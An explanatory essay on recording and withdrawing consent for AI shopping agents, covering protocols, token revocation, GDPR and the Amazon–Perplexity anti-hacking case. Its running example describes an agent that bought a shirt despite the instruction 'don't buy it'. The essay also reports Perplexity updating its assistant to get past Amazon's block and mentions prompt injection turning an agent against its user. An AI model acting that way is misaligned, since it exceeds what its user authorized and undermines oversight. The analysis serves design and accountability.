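The American Arbitration Association launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger and other backers, according to a press release that Cejvan (2026) republished as *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* argues that agents can already pay and obtain authorization, but that the law still lacks a reliable record of who agreed to what. That gap is real, though the association has a commercial interest in standards that direct disputes to arbitration.

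A website that adopts the Legal Context Protocol publishes a small file at a standard address, with a link to its terms. *The Standard* requires only one field in this file. The website can add a SHA-256 hash of the terms, and if the agent stores this hash with the transaction, anyone can later check which version applied. For expensive purchases, the agent can sign its acceptance. PYMNTS also describes a log of the terms offered and accepted, and a pause that lets a person approve high-value or unfamiliar purchases.

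The simplest version, Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1*, records very little. It needs no hash or signature, and treats an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead with a transaction as having accepted them. Under that rule, the unwanted shirt order would count as consent to the shop's terms. Whatever its legal effect, the order would be no evidence of what the user wanted. The fuller version would at least show whether the agent had accepted a no-returns policy.

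### A record for the shirt

A full record for the original shirt order could combine these ideas. The names and times below are invented.

| Field | Contents | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | task-0512, started at 2:00 p.m. on December 5 | Operator, and any company that stored the number |
| User | user-77 at the operator, customer-4821 at the shop | Operator and shop, each for its own account |
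| Agent | shopping-agent-17 | Operator |
| Instruction | "Find a shirt for less than $30, but don't buy it." | Operator, and the user if they have a copy |
| Limits | Search for 15 minutes; no purchase; no passing on of purchasing power | User, who approved them |
| Screen shown | The limits above, approved by fingerprint at 2:01 p.m. | Whoever ran the screen |
| Terms accepted | Hash of the shop's returns policy | Shop |
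| Action | Order for one blue shirt, size M, at 2:09 p.m. | Operator and shop |
| Check | None recorded | Operator |
| Result | Order number and a $33.90 charge | Shop and payment service |

The empty check is the most revealing entry. The limits were correct and the user had approved them, but the operator's software let the order through without comparing it with the limits. If the limits had been "buy one shirt", the fault would lie in how the instruction was translated into limits, and a reader could see this from the instruction in the row above. Without that instruction, the same record would seem to show that the user had authorized the purchase.

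As with approval prompts, the operator's fixed software should write the record, not the language model. A legal article on Mondaq advises companies to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent saw and why it acted. Software can save each page the agent loads. The agent's reasons are harder to recover, because a model's explanation of its own behavior may be wrong.

### Posts, messages and settings

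Card networks can require evidence that a payment was authorized and refuse the transaction without it. Nobody has comparable power over social networks, email services and account settings, and the tools for recording authorization there are less developed. If an agent publishes a post that the user wanted only as a draft, the operator can usually produce its activity log and the website can show which account posted, but neither can normally prove to the other what the user approved.

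AP2's underlying model could fill this gap. It lets developers define new kinds of mandate, so a social network could require one that contains the account, the audience and a hash of the exact text. If the agent changed a sentence after the user approved the post, the mandate would be invalid. But AP2 currently defines only checkout and payment mandates, and describes wider use as a future possibility. The FIDO Alliance has a separate working group on agents' authority beyond payments, which has not finished its specifications.

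*Acta Signed Receipts*, an Internet-Draft from August 2026, proposes signed receipts for any tool an agent uses through MCP. Software between the agent and the tool signs a receipt that records the tool's name, whether the action was allowed or refused, and the time. Anyone with the public key can verify the receipt offline. An employer could use these receipts to show that its software approved a change to an account. But a receipt leaves out the user's prompt and the details of the request, so on its own it couldn't show whether the user asked for the change or what the new setting was.

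The record is easier to assemble when one company runs both the agent and the website. Meta ran both in the case of Matt Robb's keyboard, so it could in principle match Muse's log to the Marketplace messages. But the company then holds nearly all the evidence, and it has an interest in the outcome.

### Who keeps the record

Under AP2, the agent's software or the shop would supply the Checkout Mandate in a dispute. The agent's software, the credential provider, the card network or the payment processor could supply the Payment Mandate. The specification doesn't list the user as a source for either mandate, and it doesn't define how long these companies must keep the mandates or how anyone would retrieve them. A user who closes their account with the operator could lose the best evidence of what they asked for.

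An operator's log is still useful, but some entries are more credible than others. In the shirt case, the words "don't buy it" count against the operator, so it has no reason to invent them. An entry showing that the user approved a $500 purchase is more suspect if it appears only in the operator's database.

Operators can make later changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it:

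hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone alters the instruction from 2:00 p.m., its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But an operator that controls the whole log could recalculate all of them. To prevent this, the operator has to regularly give the latest hash to someone else, such as the user or an independent timestamping service. The recipient doesn't need to see the log itself.

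Even then, the hashes can't show that an entry was false when the operator wrote it, or that the operator never recorded an action. Receipts from other companies help with both problems. If the shop signed a receipt for an order that isn't in the operator's log, the log is incomplete. The user's own copy of the limits provides a similar check at the start of the task.

### The privacy cost of keeping instructions

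The instruction is the most useful part of the record for resolving the shirt dispute, but it may also be the most private, because people tell agents why they want things. Someone asking for a shirt might mention a funeral, a job interview or a recent change in weight. A saved page from an inbox can also include other people's messages. An operator that keeps everything an agent saw will hold far more sensitive data than a shop's order history contains.

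Of the two Internet-Drafts, the one by Liu and colleagues puts the displayed text in the access token. Each website that receives the token can therefore read the text, and the draft lists the text's sensitivity among the privacy issues. The receipts in *Acta Signed Receipts* leave out the prompt, which protects it, but they would be little help to a user who needed to show that they had written "don't buy it".

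A compromise is to share only a digest of the instruction:

digest = SHA-256(random value, "Find a shirt for less than $30, but don't buy it.")

The shop and the payment service could store the digest with the order, while the user and the operator keep the words and the random value. In a dispute, the user or the operator could reveal both, and the others could confirm that the words hadn't changed. Until then, the shop would learn nothing from the digest. This works only while someone still has the words and the random value, so the operator shouldn't delete them until the period for disputing the charge ends. After that, it could delete the conversation and keep a short record of the limits, the order and the receipts.

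## How can a user withdraw consent after the agent has started?

A record of what a user approved is out of date once they change their mind. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the blue shirt when the total falls below $30, and to reorder socks every few months. A week later, they find that they already own a similar shirt and want the agent out of their account. They may want to do up to four things: stop the current task, end the agent's access to the shop, undo what it has already done, and have the data it collected deleted.

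A button marked "disconnect" seems to promise all four, but it usually does only the second.

| What the user does | Current task | Future access | Earlier actions | Data already collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses "stop" | Ends, apart from steps already under way | Remains | Remain | Remains |
| Disconnects the agent from the shop | May fail at its next request to the shop | Ends, sometimes after a delay | Remain | Remains |
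| Cancels the shirt order | May continue | Remains | The shop reverses the order if it still can | Remains |
| Deletes the conversation | May continue | Remains | Remain | The operator deletes its copy, but the shop keeps its own |

### Stopping the task

A stop button prevents the agent from choosing another step. It can't recall a request the agent has already sent, so if the agent pressed "place order" a second earlier, the shop may still accept the order.

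Longer tasks leave more actions that can continue after the user cancels. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that cancellation in MCP is cooperative, which means that the other system tries to stop but doesn't guarantee that everything has stopped. In one of their examples, the agent has made a reservation and placed a message in another company's queue. Even after the agent's software receives confirmation of the cancellation and cancels the agent's token, and the agent's program exits, the other company can still process the message and complete the reservation.

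One proposed remedy has two parts. The system stops issuing new permissions under the user's old approval, and each service blocks actions that depend on that approval when it would otherwise carry them out. In three test runs without the second part, an action scheduled earlier still went through. With both parts in place, the service rejected it. The tests didn't involve any real outside services, which would have to build the block themselves.

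Their system also reports "indeterminate" when it lacks the evidence to confirm that everything has stopped. Operators could do the same. Telling users "We couldn't confirm that the shop cancelled the reservation" is much more useful than showing a green tick that only means the operator sent a request.

### Cancelling a token

Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a web address where a program can send a token to cancel it. The authorization server checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it.

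The request to withdraw consent comes from the operator's software, perhaps after the user presses "disconnect" in the agent's app. Many websites also list connected apps on a settings page and let the user remove them there. This is safer because it works even if the operator's software is faulty or never sends the request.

Whether withdrawing consent stops the agent depends on which token the server cancels. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If a server cancels only the access token, the agent can use the refresh token to get a new one within seconds. If it cancels only the refresh token, the agent can't renew its access, but the current access token may still work.

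How long a revoked token keeps working depends on how the shop checks it. Some access tokens are only reference numbers, so the shop's order service has to look them up with the authorization server. The standard method for this is called introspection (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, 2026). The server returns whether the token is active and what it permits, so a revoked token fails at the next check.

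Other tokens, like the one for customer-4821 shown earlier, are self-contained, so the order service can verify them without contacting another system. Revoking such a token doesn't change its contents. Unless the order service receives notice of the revocation some other way, it will accept the token until the token expires.

### How much a revoked token can still do

Suppose the shop issues a self-contained token that lasts 60 minutes, the user revokes it after 5 minutes, and the agent makes two requests a minute. The number of requests that could still succeed is

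(60 − 5) × 2 = 110

If each token also stopped working after 10 uses, the agent would have used up its first token in those five minutes. In the worst case, it would get a new token just before the user revoked access, and 10 more requests would succeed.

A shorter token lifetime also helps. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes. At two requests a minute, this limits an agent as much as the cap does, but a faster agent can do more before its token expires.

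| Token | Further requests at 2 a minute | Further requests at 100 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, revoked after 5 | 110 | 5,500 |
| 5 minutes, revoked immediately | 10 | 500 |
| 10 uses, revoked immediately | 10 | 10 |

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that under a time limit the possible harm grows with the agent's speed, while a cap of *n* uses limits it to *n* operations for each credential. In a simulation with 100 operations per time step, a token with a 60-step lifetime allowed 6,000 unauthorized operations and a 50-use token allowed 50. Sending cancellation notices immediately still allowed 500, because the notices took five steps to arrive. The arithmetic is sound, but the simulation mostly confirms it, because Parakhin chose the speeds and delays.

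A cap counts all requests equally, though some matter much more than others. With a cap of ten, an agent could harmlessly view ten pages, but it could also order ten coats, so a shop would do better to allow many searches and one order. The cap also applies to each credential separately, so five agents with ten uses each could make 50 requests in total.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that a replacement token can carry the same authorization as one the agent has already used. A shop that only tracks which tokens have been used could therefore accept the same payment twice, so it needs to count uses of the underlying authorization. All its servers then need access to that count, which makes self-contained tokens less convenient. A reasonable compromise is to accept these tokens on their own for searches but check with the authorization server before every order.

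### Telling other companies

Many people sign in to shops through an account at another company, called an identity provider. If a user withdraws the agent's access there, the shop may not find out. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for one company (the "transmitter") to notify another (the "receiver") of such changes.

A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines the events. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, include one for a revoked session and one for a changed credential, such as a new password. In simplified form, a message to the shirt retailer might be:

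```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "shirts.example",
  "sub_id": {
    "user": "customer-4821",
    "session": "agent-session-93"
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "user",
      "event_timestamp": 1796479500
    }
  }
}
```

The retailer receives a message that the user ended this session at 2:05 p.m. UTC on December 5. Because the message identifies the session, the retailer can cut off the agent without logging the user out on their phone.

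The receiver decides how to respond to some events. In an example from SGNL, which sells access-management software, a person's password changes at an identity provider, and other services can either require a new login or let the person keep some or all of their access. A user who changes one password therefore can't assume that an agent has lost access everywhere.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the framework and CAEP as final standards in September 2025. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, explains that CAEP leaves developers many choices, so the foundation wrote a further specification to narrow them. That specification, still unfinished, went out for public review in July 2026, but in September the working group decided to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability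 Profile Final Specification* (2026).

The bigger limitation is that companies exchange signals only if they have arranged to do so. The July version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues would leave such arrangements optional for agents and the services they use. A company that receives notice of a revocation would have to stop using the affected tokens, including stored ones. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft.

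### Sub-agents that don't hear the news

In October 2025, South described revocation as "largely unsolved" when agents pass authority to other agents. Revocation is hardest with token formats that let the holder make a more limited copy without contacting the issuer. A shopping agent could use one to let a second agent look up the user's shirt size, and the issuer wouldn't know the copy existed. If the user then revoked the shopping agent's access, nobody would have a reliable way to tell the second agent or the services that accept its token.

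*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running after their supervisor has stopped, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them.

South suggests limiting the number of uses in case revocation comes late. South also recommends removing a compromised agent's registration and all its permissions, because an agent that loses only its current token may still be able to request another.

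*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a system in which a sub-agent's credentials expire unless its parent regularly proves it is still active. If the proof were due every minute, the sub-agent would lose access about a minute after the parent stopped. This system doesn't require a list of every sub-agent, but a brief network failure could interrupt work the user still wants.

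Alternatively, each token can include a reference to its parent token, so that a website can check the whole chain. This closes the gap if the website can reach every issuer, but the agents can no longer work without constant contact.

Cutting off every agent below a revoked one can also stop agents that are still needed. Suppose two shopping agents use the same size-checking agent, and the user dismisses only one of the shopping agents. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking the link between two agents instead of a whole branch. The size-checking agent would keep working for the second shopping agent, while an agent that got its authority only through the removed link would lose it.

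*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a much broader approach, in which a single request cancels all of a user's tokens at an authorization server and requires a new login. That would be useful after a break-in, but excessive for someone who just no longer wants the agent to buy a shirt. The February version of the draft expired on August 29, 2026.

The standards bodies have made more progress on delegating authority than on revoking it. DeCock reports that the IETF's steering group approved a method for carrying the original user's identity from one company's systems to another's. A service needs that identity to match a withdrawal to the requests it should affect, but it must also receive notice of the withdrawal. The Shared Signals group is extending its standards to agents, according to Olivier, who co-chairs another OpenID working group. South's description still holds for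 users, because the remedies for chains of agents remain proposals.

Withdrawing consent, even with instant effect, can't retrieve information the agent has already shared. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another. If the user then changes their mind, the first restaurant already has the address.

### Ending a browser agent's session

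Revoking an OAuth token doesn't affect a login cookie, so a browser agent that signed in through the ordinary login page keeps its access until its session ends.

Logging out normally ends the session only in the browser where the user does it. If the user logs out on their phone, the agent's session in the operator's cloud browser usually continues, because it has its own cookie. To end that session, the user has to log out inside the agent's browser or choose "log out of all devices", if the website has that option. When the agent works in the user's own browser, they share a cookie, so logging out ends the session for both.

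Deleting the cookie stops the agent's browser from using the session. Unlike logging out, though, it may leave the session open on the website, so a stolen copy of the cookie could still work.

Changing a password prevents anyone from logging in with the old one. Some websites also end every existing session when the password changes, but others leave them running or ask the user whether to end them. OAuth tokens may also keep working, since they don't contain the password. Users can check for remaining access afterwards in the account's lists of active sessions and connected apps.

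The agent may also be able to log in again with a saved password. Someone who wants to end its access for good should delete the login from the password manager or stop sharing it with the agent.

The controls differ between products. Closing the Muse app doesn't stop a task. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, users could interrupt it, and a single button in the settings deleted its browsing data and logged it out of every website. The button ended almost all future access through the browser, but it couldn't cancel an order or delete what the websites had recorded.

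Anthropic's Chrome extension has let users withdraw its permission for individual websites since the first trial in August 2025. Withdrawing permission leaves the user logged in, which is convenient, but only Anthropic's software enforces the restriction. An approval setting in Claude's chatbot failed in Michael and Roesner's tests, which is a reason for some caution about such controls.

A user who no longer wants the agent to buy a shirt should first stop the task, then log the agent out and delete any saved login or card it can use. They should then check for new orders, in case one went through in the meantime.

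### What the GDPR requires

Under Article 7 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relies on consent to use personal data must be able to show that the person consented. The person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Before asking for consent, the company must tell the person that they can withdraw it.

The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines give the example of a festival that collects consent online with a simple yes or no, but lets people withdraw it only by phoning a call centre during business hours. Even though the call is free, this breaks the rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. An operator that asks for consent with one click in a chat shouldn't put the withdrawal option five menus deep.

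Agents make the duty to demonstrate consent harder to meet. If a browser agent presses "accept" on a shop's tracking banner, the shop has a record of the click but may have trouble showing that it expressed the user's wishes. The operator's log might show that the user told the agent to accept such banners, or that the agent accepted only to clear the banner from the page.

These rules apply only when consent is the legal basis for using the data. A company can also use data it needs to perform a contract, so a shop doesn't need separate consent to put the customer's address on a parcel. An operator may rely on the same basis when its agent reads a page at the user's request, and the user would then end that use by cancelling the task or the service. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act includes a duty on revocation.

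Withdrawal applies to future use of the data and doesn't make earlier use unlawful. The user can also ask the company to erase the data, which it must normally do if it has no other legal basis for keeping them. It may keep what it needs for legal obligations or legal claims, such as an invoice for its tax records. If it has passed the data on, it must tell the recipients about the erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

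An agent's memory makes a user's data harder to erase. Jenkins and colleagues note that agents combine stored information with what they need to complete their tasks, so the two are hard to separate. An operator could delete the conversation about the shirt but keep a note that the user wears a medium and is looking for a job. Such notes would be easier to find and delete if the operator stored each one with the conversation it came from.

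### Withdrawing permission to buy

Consent to data use is separate from the agent's authority to buy. A user might stop the operator from using their order history for recommendations but still want the agent to reorder socks, or they might forbid further purchases but let the agent keep tracking parcels. If one switch on the settings page controlled both permissions, the user couldn't withdraw one and keep the other.

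Withdrawing consent from the agent doesn't cancel a completed contract. If the agent bought a shirt on Monday with the user's permission, disconnecting the agent on Tuesday doesn't oblige the shop to take the shirt back. The user has to cancel or return the order under the shop's policy or consumer law. In the EU, consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, with exceptions such as made-to-order goods. Since June 19, 2026, shops have had to let customers withdraw on the website or app where they made the purchase.

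A purchase is harder to resolve if the agent made it after the user pressed "disconnect" but before the shop was notified. The user should save the disconnection confirmation, which shows when they withdrew permission, and tell the shop and the operator at once. They should also tell their bank, because its duties may change once it has been notified.

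## May a website refuse an agent that its user has authorized?

No general law in the United States requires an online shop to serve a customer's AI agent, so a shop that can recognize an agent may normally block it. The law is less clear about what the shop can do if the company behind the agent gets around the block. Amazon and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser called Comet, have been fighting over this in court since November 2025.

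### Amazon's complaint

Comet includes an assistant that can shop in the user's signed-in Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the assistant its own user-agent string, which Amazon could have used to recognize and block it.

According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, to keep Comet out of customer accounts, and Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours. The complaint also says that Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September to say that Comet's activities were unauthorized.

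On October 31, Amazon sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop. In it, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming any responsibility for data security.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of covertly accessing customer accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing. Perplexity had already rejected such claims and said Amazon was using its market dominance to stifle competition.

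The customers had given the assistant permission to use their accounts. Amazon argued that the assistant needed Amazon's permission too.

### What counts as unauthorized access

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking that carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a "protected" computer (which includes practically any computer on the internet) without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

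Congress wrote the CFAA with break-ins in mind, and courts have disagreed about how much else it covers. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that this did not violate the CFAA. A person "exceeds authorized access" by getting information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by looking up permitted information for a bad reason. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether written rules could close it or only technical barriers could.

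An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, was more helpful to Amazon. Power ran a website that let people see several social networks in one place. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, which it used to send promotional messages. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, ruled that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own. The judges compared this to a person who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can make that person leave even though the friend gave permission. But the judges also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

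The Comet case closely resembled Power because both companies entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission, received an explicit refusal from the website and, if the complaint is right, worked around a block.

### The March injunction

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case proceeds. The injunction would have kept the assistant out of the password-protected parts of the store. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, Chesney found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered accounts with users' permission but without Amazon's, and had sent private account information to Perplexity's servers.

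The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction on March 17, the day it was due to take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). Perplexity's customers could therefore keep using the assistant during the appeal.

### Who accessed Amazon?

On August 4, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated (cancelled) the injunction. Their reasoning depended on what happens when a user asks Comet's assistant to find something on Amazon.

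1. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser.

2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers for analysis.

3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.

4. The user's browser follows the instructions and communicates with Amazon.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system and "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their conclusion that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the person who accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. If Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, Amazon's refusal to authorize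 it could not make it liable under the CFAA.

The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same ground. In that case, Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court had assumed that Power had access and focused on authorization. The judges found Comet closer to the browser extension in a 2022 case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*. That extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant did more than that, but it also worked without direct contact between the two companies' servers.

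They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favor of the accused. Under Amazon's interpretation, customers might commit a crime by using an AI-assisted browser.

Amazon also had not shown that it needed an injunction. It argued that the assistant might miss the best price or product for a customer, but the judges found this evidence weak and abstract. They also found its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

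Calling the assistant a tool does little by itself to help Perplexity, since hackers also use tools and we hold them responsible. The result depends on the route the data took. That gives developers a fairly clear rule, but it is an odd way to assign responsibility when Perplexity's servers work out how to navigate the store. At the June hearing, Stockopedia reports, Judge Eric Tung described another view, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. On that view, Comet looks much more like Power.

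The judges decided who accessed the store, not whether the user wanted everything the assistant did there. If Comet had bought the unwanted shirt, their reasoning would mean that the user had accessed the store, but not necessarily that the user had agreed to the order.

### The case since August

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and limited its decision to access under the two anti-hacking laws. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law. A footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. The judges also left open whether new facts could show that Perplexity controls the assistant in a way that amounts to Perplexity itself entering Amazon's servers. Because they were reviewing a preliminary injunction, they judged only whether Amazon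 was likely to win on the evidence so far.

Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger group of eleven judges. The court refused on September 10, and no judge had asked for a vote on it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

Amazon then returned to the district court with an amended complaint. It accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The appeal depended on what those servers do, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it.

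Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the amended case at a hearing on November 20. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge indicated at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. The argument that only customers had accessed the store would not apply to a claim about the employees' own actions.

Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that by December 1 the judge had dismissed part of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims, because at this stage a judge normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they could support a claim. The August decision has therefore not settled the matter even for Perplexity's own products.

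### How a cloud agent might fare

Many agents, including Meta's Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser, run on remote machines that the operator provides, not on the customer's computer. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on such an agent, so the last two rows of this table are inferences from its reasoning.

| Product | What contacts the website | Who accesses the website? |
|---|---|---|
| Power's website | Power's systems | The court assumed that Power did |
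| BrandTotal's extension | The user's browser | BrandTotal did not, for the data its extension passively collected |
| Comet, as described in the appeal | The user's browser | The user, according to the Ninth Circuit |
| Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT's Chrome extension | The user's browser | Probably the user |
| Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser | A remote machine from the operator | Unclear, with a stronger case that the operator does |

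Amazon would have a stronger argument against Meta than it had against Perplexity. A machine that Meta provides stores the customer's login and contacts Amazon directly, and Amazon has told Meta to stop. If a court decided that Meta was the one accessing the store, *Power Ventures* would suggest that the customer's permission was not enough. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't relay their communications through the user's computer.

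Meta could reply that the customer is still the one shopping. It describes Muse's machine as a "dedicated computer in the cloud" that Muse shares with its user, and says it stores login details there instead of in Meta's central systems. If a person rents a remote computer and uses it to sign in to Amazon, surely that person, not the company that owns the hardware, is accessing Amazon.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, points to a copyright case that offers some support. Cablevision, a television company, recorded programs on its own equipment at its customers' request. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they had pressed the button.

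This comparison is more convincing when the user asks Muse to buy a particular shirt than when the agent finds its own work overnight. Without a user present or a specific request, the agent is harder to describe as the user's tool. So a cloud operator probably has a weaker defense than Perplexity had, though Amazon would still need to prove intent, loss and the other elements of the claim. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon declined to comment on possible legal action against Meta.

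If courts do adopt this distinction, operators will have a reason to run agents on their customers' own computers. That may reduce the operator's legal risk but increase the customer's security risk, since an agent in a personal browser may also be able to reach the customer's email and bank accounts.

### Terms that forbid agents

Amazon blocked Muse on September 20 under its Conditions of Use, a contract that shoppers accept when they open an account. Meta is not a party to that contract. Search Engine Journal points out that Amazon's complaints about Muse all concern Meta's conduct, although the terms it is enforcing bind the shopper.

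A shop can enforce such terms by blocking the session or closing the account. It could also sue the customer for breach of contract, though few shops would want to do this over a small purchase. American courts usually enforce terms that a customer clearly accepted, for instance by ticking a box. They are more reluctant to enforce terms that a shop only links to at the bottom of the page.

Many websites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not fetch. When Search Engine Journal checked Amazon's file on September 22, it listed by name 99 agents, including three of Google's, that should not fetch any page in the store. Amazon could not list Muse because Meta had published no label for it. The file also cannot stop a program that ignores it.

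An operator that has accepted the terms itself faces more legal risk. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that the data company hiQ did not access LinkedIn "without authorization" under the CFAA when it collected data from public profiles. But later that year, a district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction requiring hiQ to stop scraping.

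An operator may also be liable when its customers run the software. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, which supplied software for buying up scarce concert tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, ticket brokers ran the software with some continuing help from RMG. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Amazon might similarly win against Perplexity on grounds other than hacking, for example by showing that Perplexity wrongfully led customers to break their contracts.

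Relying on terms of service is a problem for ordinary people, because an agent that compares shirts at six shops may break the rules of three of them without the user knowing. Goldman worries that people could face serious legal exposure if they don't check for permission at every website they visit. Goldman also accepts that websites need some legal power to refuse visitors in order to fend off hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

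An operator could reduce this problem by having its software check a shop's policy on agents before signing in and tell the user if the shop forbids them. The user could then visit the shop themselves, which the shop presumably welcomes.

### Security and disclosure

Amazon's best argument is that it has to protect accounts when it cannot tell what is operating them. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse works with placeholders, which separate software replaces with the real credentials only when a request leaves the machine. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's description and no published evidence from Amazon for its claim.

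The general concern is stronger than Amazon's evidence for it. A prompt injection could turn a signed-in agent against its user, and the shop would be among the first places the damage appeared. A shop that knows an agent is present can ask for another confirmation before a large order or a change of address, but it wouldn't know to do this if the agent looked like an ordinary customer.

This is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves, but a weaker reason to ban every agent that does. Perplexity and Meta have undermined their own position by leaving their agents unlabeled. They may reasonably fear that Amazon would use a label to block them, since Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet came out that Perplexity's products were unwelcome. But a customer's right to choose an agent doesn't obviously include a right to hide it from the shop.

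Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some merit. If an app gets an order wrong, the restaurant may face an angry customer it never dealt with directly, just as a shop has to handle returns and complaints when an agent buys the wrong shirt.

Amazon compares agents to delivery apps, but a delivery app sells a service built around the restaurant's food, whereas an agent signs in as someone who is already Amazon's customer. The agent is also a little like a relative whom the customer has asked to place an order, and few shops would object to that. Unlike relatives, though, millions of agents may come from one company and share the same faults, and Amazon's comparison works best on this point.

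### Advertising and competition

Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and much of that depends on people looking at its pages. Perplexity argued in a November 2025 filing that Amazon's real concern was this revenue, because "AI agents don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements (quoted in Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising*, 2026).

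Amazon denied this and said its reputation would suffer when customers missed cheaper products, lower shipping costs or faster delivery. For example, Amazon had said in its October letter that Comet did not offer to add a product to a customer's existing deliveries, which can save time and reduce the number of shipments.

These disadvantages are real, but they mostly affect the customer, who can decide whether the convenience is worth it. Someone who asks an agent to buy socks may be happy to miss the recommendations.

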